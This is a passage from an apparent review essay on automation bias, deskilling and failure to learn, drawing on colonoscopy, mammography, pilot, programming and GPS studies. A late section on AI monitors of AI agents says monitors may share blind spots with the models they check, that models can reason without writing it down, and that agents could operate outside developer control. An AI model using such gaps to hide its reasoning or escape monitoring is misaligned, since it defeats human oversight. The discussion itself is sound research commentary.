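Doctors' responses to painkiller warnings show why the user's own method matters. Some people carry a gene variant that makes them break down common anti-inflammatory painkillers slowly, which raises their risk of side effects. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about such patients. Doctors accepted 63% of the alerts, so they do heed warnings that are specific to the patient. But they accepted only 40% when the patient had taken one of these painkillers before, compared with 96% when the patient had not. They apparently trusted a patient's past experience of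 the drug more than a genetic warning. Rheumatologists, who know these drugs well, accepted 43%, while emergency doctors accepted 96%, although rheumatologists probably also saw more patients who had taken the drugs before.

Whether people are free to ignore a tool may matter even more. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes one hospital's software that checked prescriptions and responded with reminders, warnings or mandatory alerts. Reminders stopped 0.99% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings 54.2%, and mandatory alerts 96.9%. The hospital kept the strongest alerts for the most serious problems, which explains part of the difference. Still, doctors disregarded nearly all of the 52,146 reminders, which were the easiest to dismiss.

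The third condition helps explain why the mammography software lasted. A radiologist could glance at a false mark and move on, while the larger burden fell on the women who came back for unnecessary tests and the insurers who paid for them. By contrast, a programmer whose colleagues complain about a wordy AI reviewer has a reason to change it the same day.

The lung-clot tool is a useful test of these conditions because its users were experts who had their own method and were free to reject what it flagged. They rejected less of it over time, most likely because most of the alerts were right. If so, expertise and free choice are not enough to make people ignore a tool, and people will ignore a more accurate tool less, even if they could manage without it.

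## The prediction that people will rely on the tools and lose the skill

The opposite prediction is that people will keep the AI tool and lose the skill. It includes over-reliance, deskilling, and newcomers never learning to work without the tool.

People often quote evidence for one of these effects as if it showed another, but each needs its own kind of study:

- **Over-reliance:** researchers give people a tool that is sometimes wrong, and compare them with people who have no tool.
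- **Deskilling:** researchers test experienced people without the tool, both before and after they have used it.
- **Failure to learn:** researchers train one group of beginners with the tool and another without it, then test both groups unaided.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) set out the reasoning behind this prediction in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper of only a few pages. It runs roughly as follows:

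1. Designers automate whatever they can, and leave a human operator to watch the system and take over if it fails.
2. To take over, the operator needs manual skill to steady the process, and needs to understand it well enough to work out what has gone wrong.
3. People keep up these skills by using them, but the automation now does the work that gave them practice.
4. A formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one".
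5. The operator has to take over when something unusual has happened, so the job calls for more skill than before.

Her example of a manual skill was moving an industrial process to a new level. An experienced operator does this smoothly with very few actions, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting the target.

According to this argument, a more reliable system leaves its operator less prepared to take over. Suppose an operator works 1,600 hours a year with a system that fails once every 50 hours, and so takes over 32 times a year. If engineers reduce failures to once every 5,000 hours, the operator takes over about once every three years.

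Bainbridge also pointed out that the people then supervising automated plants had learned by doing the work manually, and that later generations would not. Her argument therefore applies to people who never learn a skill as well as to those who lose it. It includes no estimate of how fast skills fade or which ones fade first. It matters only where a person still has to step in.

### Checking less while the tool is on

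Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and said it leads people to monitor badly and make biased decisions. "Automation bias" is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow a machine over other available evidence.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a well-known experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Some students had a computer that prompted them when a gauge needed attention, but it occasionally failed. When it did, they noticed 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students without the computer, although both groups could see the gauges.

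Professionals are susceptible too, not only students with little at stake in a simulator. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group did so 20% of the time and the most experienced group 46%.

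This can be true even if radiologists give AI too little weight, as Agarwal and colleagues found. A radiologist who gives a wrong prediction only a quarter of the weight a correct one would deserve still shifts toward the wrong answer. The tasks also differed, because Dratsch's radiologists had to choose a category and Agarwal's estimated a probability.

In a newer experiment, reported in *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group had an agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code.

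Students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on the questions. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically, or pasted in the task description as a prompt, tended to understand their code less. Most students still preferred agents because they were quick and easy to use. The agent showed each change for approval and summarised what it had done, so students could have checked its work but often didn't.

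The questions only partly tested the ability to check code. For many, students had to recall which functions or page elements their code contained, but a programmer reviewing code can look at it. Questions about what would happen if someone changed a piece of the code are closer to what a reviewer has to work out, and the two groups did not clearly differ on those.

Over-reliance can do more harm than a considerable loss of skill, at least while the tool is on. Let *t* be the share of hazards the tool flags, *c* the share of unflagged cases the person checks, and *s* the share of hazards the person finds in the cases they check. If the person acts on every correct flag, and the tool's misses are no harder to spot than other hazards, then

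share of hazards missed = (1 − t) × (1 − c × s)

Take a tool and a doctor who would each find 90% of hazards alone. The doctor's habits and skill then make this difference:

| Doctor's behaviour | Hazards missed with the tool on | Hazards missed if the tool is off and the doctor checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every case, skill intact | 1% | 10% |
| Checks half the unflagged cases, skill intact | 5.5% | 10% |
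| Checks no unflagged cases, skill intact | 10% | 10% |
| Checks every case, but now finds only 70% of hazards | 3% | 30% |

The deskilled doctor in the last row looks better than the careless ones until the tool fails, so a hospital that measures only the combined performance of doctor and tool could miss a serious loss of skill.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that using AI makes experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

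*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it.

In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the AI, or 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

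This design can't prove that the AI caused the decline, because no comparison group of clinics went without AI over the same six months. Switching the AI on and off by date allows a fair comparison of examinations with and without it, but every doctor had already been exposed to AI by then, so that comparison can't show whether the exposure caused the decline.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme during the study, on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after it. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a fall, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

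The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest. Regression to the mean would lead us to expect some of this, because a clinic that happens to have an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, with or without new equipment.

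There was no sign that the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before the AI and 0.063 after. They found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a difference.

If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less careful rather than less able. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades, especially when they were still practising it on days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support. A doctor with a habit of looking less carefully might drop it after a warning, while one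 who has lost the ability would need retraining.

### Two studies that found no deskilling

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma, so its rates can't be compared directly with those of the Polish study.

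| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after using the AI as before. Three of the six got worse and three got better. The inexperienced doctors found more while the AI was on, and the study detected no lasting change after it was turned off. Some of these doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and all gained experience during the study, which could have hidden a harmful effect of the AI.

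In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the odds before. The corresponding figure for experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely among them. A smaller fall would fit both studies.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Perhaps people look less carefully while they are used to having the tool, and recover after it is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the AI very little. It didn't help them find more, some doctors complained about its sounds, and both groups spent longer inspecting the bowel while it was on.

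A Japanese study makes the first explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a Yokohama hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. The hospital used both kinds of room throughout the three-year study, much as the Polish clinics alternated AI use between days. Yet detection without AI did not decline. Doctors with high initial detection rates maintained them, and those with low initial rates showed no significant change. The study was observational and covered only one hospital, and ordinary learning over three years could have masked some deskilling.

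*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Two later studies found no decline, so the Polish study only weakly supports the claim that AI generally deskills experienced doctors. It does justify better trials, ideally ones that randomly assign some clinics to get the AI later.

### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have with AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

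The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan their instruments well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*, they struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display, decide which navigational step came next, and recognise when an instrument had failed.

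Noticing that an instrument has failed when no alarm sounds is a checking skill. Bainbridge gave manual control as her example of a skill that deteriorates, but the pilots in this study had kept their manual skill better than their judgement. Earlier research on pilots returning from a break in flying found a similar pattern. Doctors reading scans and programmers reviewing code rely almost entirely on judgement, the kind of skill the pilots retained less well.

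The study did not measure the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had always flown by hand, so they may have been weak at these tasks from the start. But pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the thinking tasks. This suggests that supervising a system can preserve some skills if the supervisor follows what it is doing. It could also mean that less capable pilots were more easily distracted.

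### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when an AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

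Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives average quiz scores of 50% for the programmers who had AI and 67% for those who didn't. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, though they also describe it as 17%. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

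The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one, and had fixed them on their own. Many of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so the programmers learned about the library by fixing them. When an assistant prevents such errors, programmers don't get to practice finding them.

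Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
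| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn, but the groups were tiny and the participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been better or more curious programmers.

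The experiment took about an hour, whereas people learn a trade over years. The participants' jobs also didn't depend on knowing Trio, so they had less reason to study it. On the other hand, the assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an old model by now, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do more of the work to reduce learning further. In one of their pilot studies, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, which is a sign of how readily people rely on it.

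The result is about failure to learn. It doesn't show that AI would damage the skills these programmers already had, and most had been programming for at least four years. A software company's current staff could remain good reviewers while the next generation fails to learn the skill, as Bainbridge predicted for industrial plants.

### Other experiments on learning

Several other studies also support this prediction, although they differ on how much the loss of skill depends on how people use AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high school students mathematics problems to practise. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports that students with an AI that would solve the problems for them did better in practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test that everyone took unaided. A third group, whose AI tutor probed their knowledge and didn't hand over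 the answers, did no worse on that test than the students who had practised without AI. This is better evidence that the form of help matters than Shen and Tamkin's groups provide, because the researchers decided which version each student had.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking AI for help, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse than those who didn't once the help was gone. People who struggle with puzzles are probably more likely to ask for help, so this comparison alone can't show that the help caused the difference.

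Balepur and colleagues then had all their students extend their own programs without the agent. The students who had used the agent did slightly better, because they started from better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code, these students did worse than the others. Someone who starts with good code can therefore keep extending it for a while without fully understanding it.

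Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked for signs of AI use in people's practice records. Stronger signs went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users who had been on teams for major international contests. These contests ban AI, so the people who reach them may be the ones who use it to practise more effectively. Strong programmers may also improve regardless of their tools.

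### Inuit hunters and GPS

Blind travellers gave up the Sonic Torch, but Inuit hunters in the Canadian Arctic adopted satellite navigation, which partly replaced their older wayfinding skills. Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs described the change in *Satellite Culture* (2005), a study of Igloolik, an island community in Nunavut.

Hunters there had long found their way across land and sea ice that can look featureless to an outsider. They read the direction of snowdrifts shaped by the prevailing wind, and used the stars, landmarks, currents and detailed knowledge of named places. Young people learned this over many years by travelling with older relatives. In the late 1990s hunters began to carry GPS receivers, which show the direction to a chosen point, work in fog and darkness, and take little time to learn.

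Its benefit was therefore large and immediate, unlike that of most electronic travel aids. But the receiver has no information about the ice, and the straight line to a destination may cross thin ice or open water that an experienced hunter would avoid. Batteries also fail in extreme cold, and a traveller who has been following the arrow may have paid little attention to the way back. Older hunters worried that young people were setting out with receivers but lacked the knowledge to notice when the route was dangerous.

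GPS added to a skill the older hunters already had, and they could check its route against what they saw. The main concern was that young hunters would not learn the skill. In that respect, the hunters are more like the programmers than the doctors, except that a mistake could be fatal.

Aporta and Higgs relied on fieldwork and interviews, so they couldn't measure how much skill people lost or how much of the loss GPS caused. Other changes had already reduced the time young people spent learning on the land. Families had moved from camps into permanent settlements, children went to school, and snowmobiles had replaced dog teams, so travellers moved faster and had less time to study the ground. GPS probably sped up a decline that had already begun.

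### Whether AI use lowers general ability

Some people fear that AI will make its users less intelligent as well as less skilled. Cash and colleagues argue that these two effects should be considered separately. People learn a skill for a particular kind of task, such as arithmetic or flying. Basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, support many skills. Cash and colleagues think that people who hand a task over to AI entirely will almost certainly learn it less well or lose some of their skill at it. They are much less sure that this will harm basic abilities.

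They base this on research into cognitive training. People who practise a memory task get better at that task but hardly improve at anything else. They infer that losing some practice may not lower people's basic abilities much, since months of deliberate practice barely raise them.

That inference is reasonable but not certain, because a capacity that is hard to raise above its normal level could still decline after years of disuse. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling is associated with modest gains in basic abilities, so large changes in how people use their minds may have some effect. They leave open what happens when people rely on AI for decades or from early childhood, which studies lasting an hour or a few months can't show.

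Their distinction is less reassuring for the oversight of AI than it sounds, because finding a tumour on a scan or an error in a program is a learned skill, and they expect learned skills to suffer. A radiologist could keep an excellent memory and full attention and still miss a tumour for lack of recent practice at reading scans without help.

It is also hard to tell how widespread such losses are. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments in which people perform better with AI but afterwards do no better, or do worse, without it. The paper does not conclude that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. Companies have detailed records of how people use AI at work, but these contain little about what they can do without it. A hospital can look up how often its radiologists agree with an AI tool, but it would have to turn the tool off and test them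 to find out how well they read scans on their own.

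## The view that a skill can be given up when the tool checks better

A hospital may not need to know how well its radiologists read scans alone if they never have to read them that way. People have given up many skills with little harm. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and guide dog handlers do without most of the information a cane gives about the ground. On this view, a hospital should judge a doctor and an AI tool by how many tumours they find together and how many healthy people they call back for tests. If they do better together than doctors used to do alone, the doctors' loss of some unaided skill matters little.

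### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The best evidence for this view comes from the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening, and researchers at Lund University tested whether AI could take over much of the second reader's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening.

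The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms with a score of 10, and one read the rest. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced the reading workload by 44%. If every mammogram in the standard group had two readings, about 88% of those in the AI group must have had only one.

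The researchers then followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Screening either missed these cancers or took place before they were visible, and they tend to be more aggressive than others. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with the detection figures from an earlier analysis, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

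| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met this aim. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), so the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's headline goes further than the evidence.

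The rise in sensitivity came mostly from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, so those women may have benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses, so it can't show how many cancers belong to each group.

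These results are still impressive for a method that needs little more than half the reading. ecancer reports that the researchers think the results could justify using AI in screening programmes, particularly where staff are short. Many Swedish regions have already started using it.

But MASAI tested removing a second reader, and a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Recruitment also lasted only 20 months, and the radiologists had presumably learned to read mammograms without AI. The trial therefore can't show how well the method would work with radiologists who had lost that skill or never learned it.

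### Tools that work without the specialist

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes software that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy (damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye) without a specialist reading the images. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people who did not have the disease. These results met the targets that researchers had agreed with the US regulator.

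A person can also add nothing to a good tool. In another trial, 50 doctors worked through six written cases, and half of the doctors could use GPT-4, an older language model. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Someone who cared only about the result would have left these cases to the model, but people had already examined the patients and written down what mattered, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

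### Colonoscopy with the AI switched on

Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, pooled 48 randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy, with 38,986 patients. The three systems with the best evidence raised the adenoma detection rate by 15% to 26% in relative terms. If doctors without AI would find an adenoma in 250 of every 1,000 patients, doctors with one of these systems would find one in about 288 to 315. The detection rate was higher with AI in 42 of the trials and lower in six.

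AI also reduced the share of adenomas that doctors missed, from 35.3% to 16.1% in a pooled analysis of more than 30,000 people cited in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. Beginners benefit too, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, another analysis of randomised trials. A clinic might therefore get good results from doctors who would do less well without AI.

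How much patients gain is less clear, because most of the extra growths are tiny. *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026) pooled 13 trials and found almost all of the benefit in polyps of 5 mm or less. The evidence was weak, and the researchers' listed affiliations include a company that makes such a system. In one Italian trial, however, doctors using AI also found more adenomas of 6 to 9 mm.

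Advanced neoplasias, which are cancers and the growths most likely to become cancers, matter more. In the pooled analysis of more than 30,000 people, doctors found them in 12.7% of patients examined with AI and 11.5% of those examined without it. ACP Gastroenterology's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) describes an analysis that found no difference in the number detected per examination. Current medical guidance does not recommend for or against routine use of AI in colonoscopies.

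These trials don't show that a doctor could do without skill in colonoscopy. A doctor can miss a growth by failing to recognise it on the screen or by never bringing it into view. The AI helps only with recognition, so the doctor still has to steer the camera and expose the whole bowel wall.

### When the tool is unavailable

Critics of replacement often ask what happens when the tool breaks down. On average, a rare breakdown adds little harm. The deskilled doctor in the earlier example misses 3% of hazards with the tool on and 30% with it off. If the tool is available for 99% of cases, the share missed is

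0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 30% ≈ 3.3%

A doctor who kept the full skill of 90% but never had the tool would miss 10%. The deskilled doctor would do worse overall only if the tool were unavailable for more than a quarter of cases. By the same calculation, the fall in unaided detection in the Polish colonoscopy study looks less alarming, provided that the AI helps while it is on.

A tool's average performance is a poor guide to whether people can give up a skill if the task can't wait until the tool is working again. A screening clinic can usually delay its readings for a day, but a navigator at sea still needs to know where the ship is. If an enemy jams the ship's satellite signals, the navigator will lose them when mistakes are most dangerous.

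The US Navy stopped teaching its officers celestial navigation after GPS made it seem unnecessary, but later changed its mind. Navigators using this method measure the angles of the sun, moon and stars above the horizon with a sextant, then work out the ship's position. According to Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*, the Navy's officer training programme at universities dropped the subject in 2000, and the Naval Academy followed in 2006. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* puts the end of the academy's full class in the late 1990s, so the academy may have cut the subject in stages.

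Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation* reports that the Navy restored celestial navigation training for ship navigators in 2011. The Naval Academy resumed lessons in 2015. An officer who taught there told the press that the Navy had dropped the skill because computers are great, but "there's no backup". Cyberattacks were one worry. Arneson adds electrical failures and faulty satellites, and thinks these are more likely than an attack. The U.S. Naval Institute describes a similar reversal at the Coast Guard Academy, which did not teach the subject from 2005 to 2008.

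This is a good example of why people keep a fallback, but it doesn't show that dropping the skill did any damage. Arneson mentions no accident caused by the gap. The new lessons took up only three hours of one course, enough to teach the principles but hardly enough to make someone quick and accurate with a sextant. Nearly 600 students a summer also got some practice at sea.

The Navy could also bring the skill back fairly easily, since it still had textbooks and people who had learned it. Reviving a skill would be harder after forty years, or if nobody could learn it from a book. Spotting a faint tumour may be such a skill, because radiologists learn it by looking at thousands of scans.

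Losing a skill may also do harm while the tool is working. Seck (2026), in *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?*, describes a yearlong study that is using virtual reality to compare what people notice and remember with and without navigation aids. If GPS users notice less of their surroundings, carrying a backup such as a sextant will not fix that.

### Whether the person and the tool miss the same cases

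The doctor in the example missed only 3% of hazards because the calculation assumed that the doctor and the tool made independent errors. This assumption matters a great deal. For any two checkers,

share missed by both = share the tool misses × share of those cases the person also misses

Suppose the person and the tool each miss 10% of hazards. If their errors are independent, the person misses 10% of the hazards the tool misses, so 1% of all hazards get past both. If the person misses half of the hazards the tool misses, 5% get past both. If they miss exactly the same hazards, 10% get past both, and the second check catches no additional hazards.

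In breast screening, the errors of radiologists and software overlap a good deal. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the kind of software used in MASAI on past mammograms. The newer of two versions gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening.

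Some of this overlap is unavoidable. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. In 68.9% of cases, they saw no abnormality even in hindsight. Keeping radiologists' skills in practice would not have helped them find those cancers. The AI may still help with some of them, since it gave its top score to nearly half of interval cancers. However, a radiologist who sees nothing on the mammogram may not act on the score.

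A better tool doesn't always reduce the overlap. The older version of the software gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, and the newer version improved on this by more than six percentage points. For interval cancers, the newer version did no better (44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older one).

People can also become more likely to miss what the tool misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% when working alone but only 39% when they could see its results. If a tool missed 10% of cancers, the tool and the reader would both miss 2.9% of all cancers at the first rate and 6.1% at the second. The experiment was small and included an unusually high number of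 AI errors, so the effect in ordinary screening may be smaller.

Training may not prevent this. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those given advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given advice without them. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the course may still have reduced the effect.

Hospitals can keep the two checks separate by hiding the AI's result until the radiologists have given theirs. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's score. If the score was high enough, the case went to a discussion meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement was found to be better than the conventional one, and it also keeps the radiologists in practice. But it gives up MASAI's main saving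 in work, because two radiologists still read every mammogram.

### Who checks the tool

If nobody can do a task unaided, it may be hard to tell when a tool starts to do it badly, but keeping skilled people does not guarantee that they will notice. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. Researchers later compared its predictions with the records of 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could diagnose sepsis themselves, but each saw the alerts for one patient at a time and could not see the overall error rate.

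Supporters of replacement can cite this in their favour. The researchers found the fault by comparing predictions with outcomes, which doesn't require them to make the predictions themselves. MASAI used the same approach when it counted interval cancers. A cancer diagnosed a year after a clear mammogram is evidence against the screening method, whether or not any radiologist could have seen it.

Outcomes can take years to measure. The final MASAI results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. They apply to version 1.7 of the software, but hospitals can now buy version 2.1. A hospital that relied only on interval cancers would always be judging an old version.

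Some tasks have no clear later outcome to check against, so researchers use expert opinion as the standard. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, scored chest X-ray readings against the judgement of five specialists. If radiologists no longer learned to read X-rays unaided, nobody could assemble such a panel for the next tool. The case for giving up a skill is therefore much stronger where later events show who was right.

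### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

AI companies already use AI to check work that people could not check in full. An agent may take thousands of actions in a day, and a company may run many agents. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) states that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

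Independence is a particular concern because developers often build the monitors from their own models. A monitor that shares its training with the agent may share its mistakes, as two radiologists with the same teacher might overlook the same kind of tumour.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which Anthropic's model Claude is used to check its own conversations for signs that a user is trying to do harm. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and the model generates an assessment of whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

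At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two AI systems, so a harmful conversation that both missed would not lower them. However, Zhang and colleagues report that the method has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so it can't miss everything they miss. Anthropic uses it as one of several layers.

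People can still read a sample of conversations and judge them themselves. They have no such skill with a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that translates these numbers into text. One part of the tool writes a description, and another tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards good reconstructions, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is true.

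Researchers therefore need another way to check the translations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared them with the results of independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Because the researchers already knew what was wrong, they could score the tool without being able to read the numbers themselves. The agents did better with the tool than with the alternatives, although a planted fault may be easier to find than an accidental one.

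Interest in such tools is growing because monitors that read only a model's output and written reasoning may catch less in future. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support Anthropic's production monitors, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are like a secondary aid, which a blind traveller can use safely only with a cane or a guide dog.

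monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test the monitors. The evaluators would check whether the monitors cover every internal use of agents, whether they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and whether the monitors themselves deserve trust. A first pilot is planned with OpenAI. Outsiders would have less reason than the developer to overlook a fault, but they would probably need AI tools of their own to get through the records.

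## Where the comparison between canes and AI tools holds and fails

Blind travellers find out for themselves that an aid misses kerbs, because they trip over them, but a hospital or a software company can use an AI tool for months without learning what it has missed. This is probably the difference between canes and AI tools that most affects whether people will ignore a tool or rely on it until their own skill fades.

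### How plainly people feel a miss

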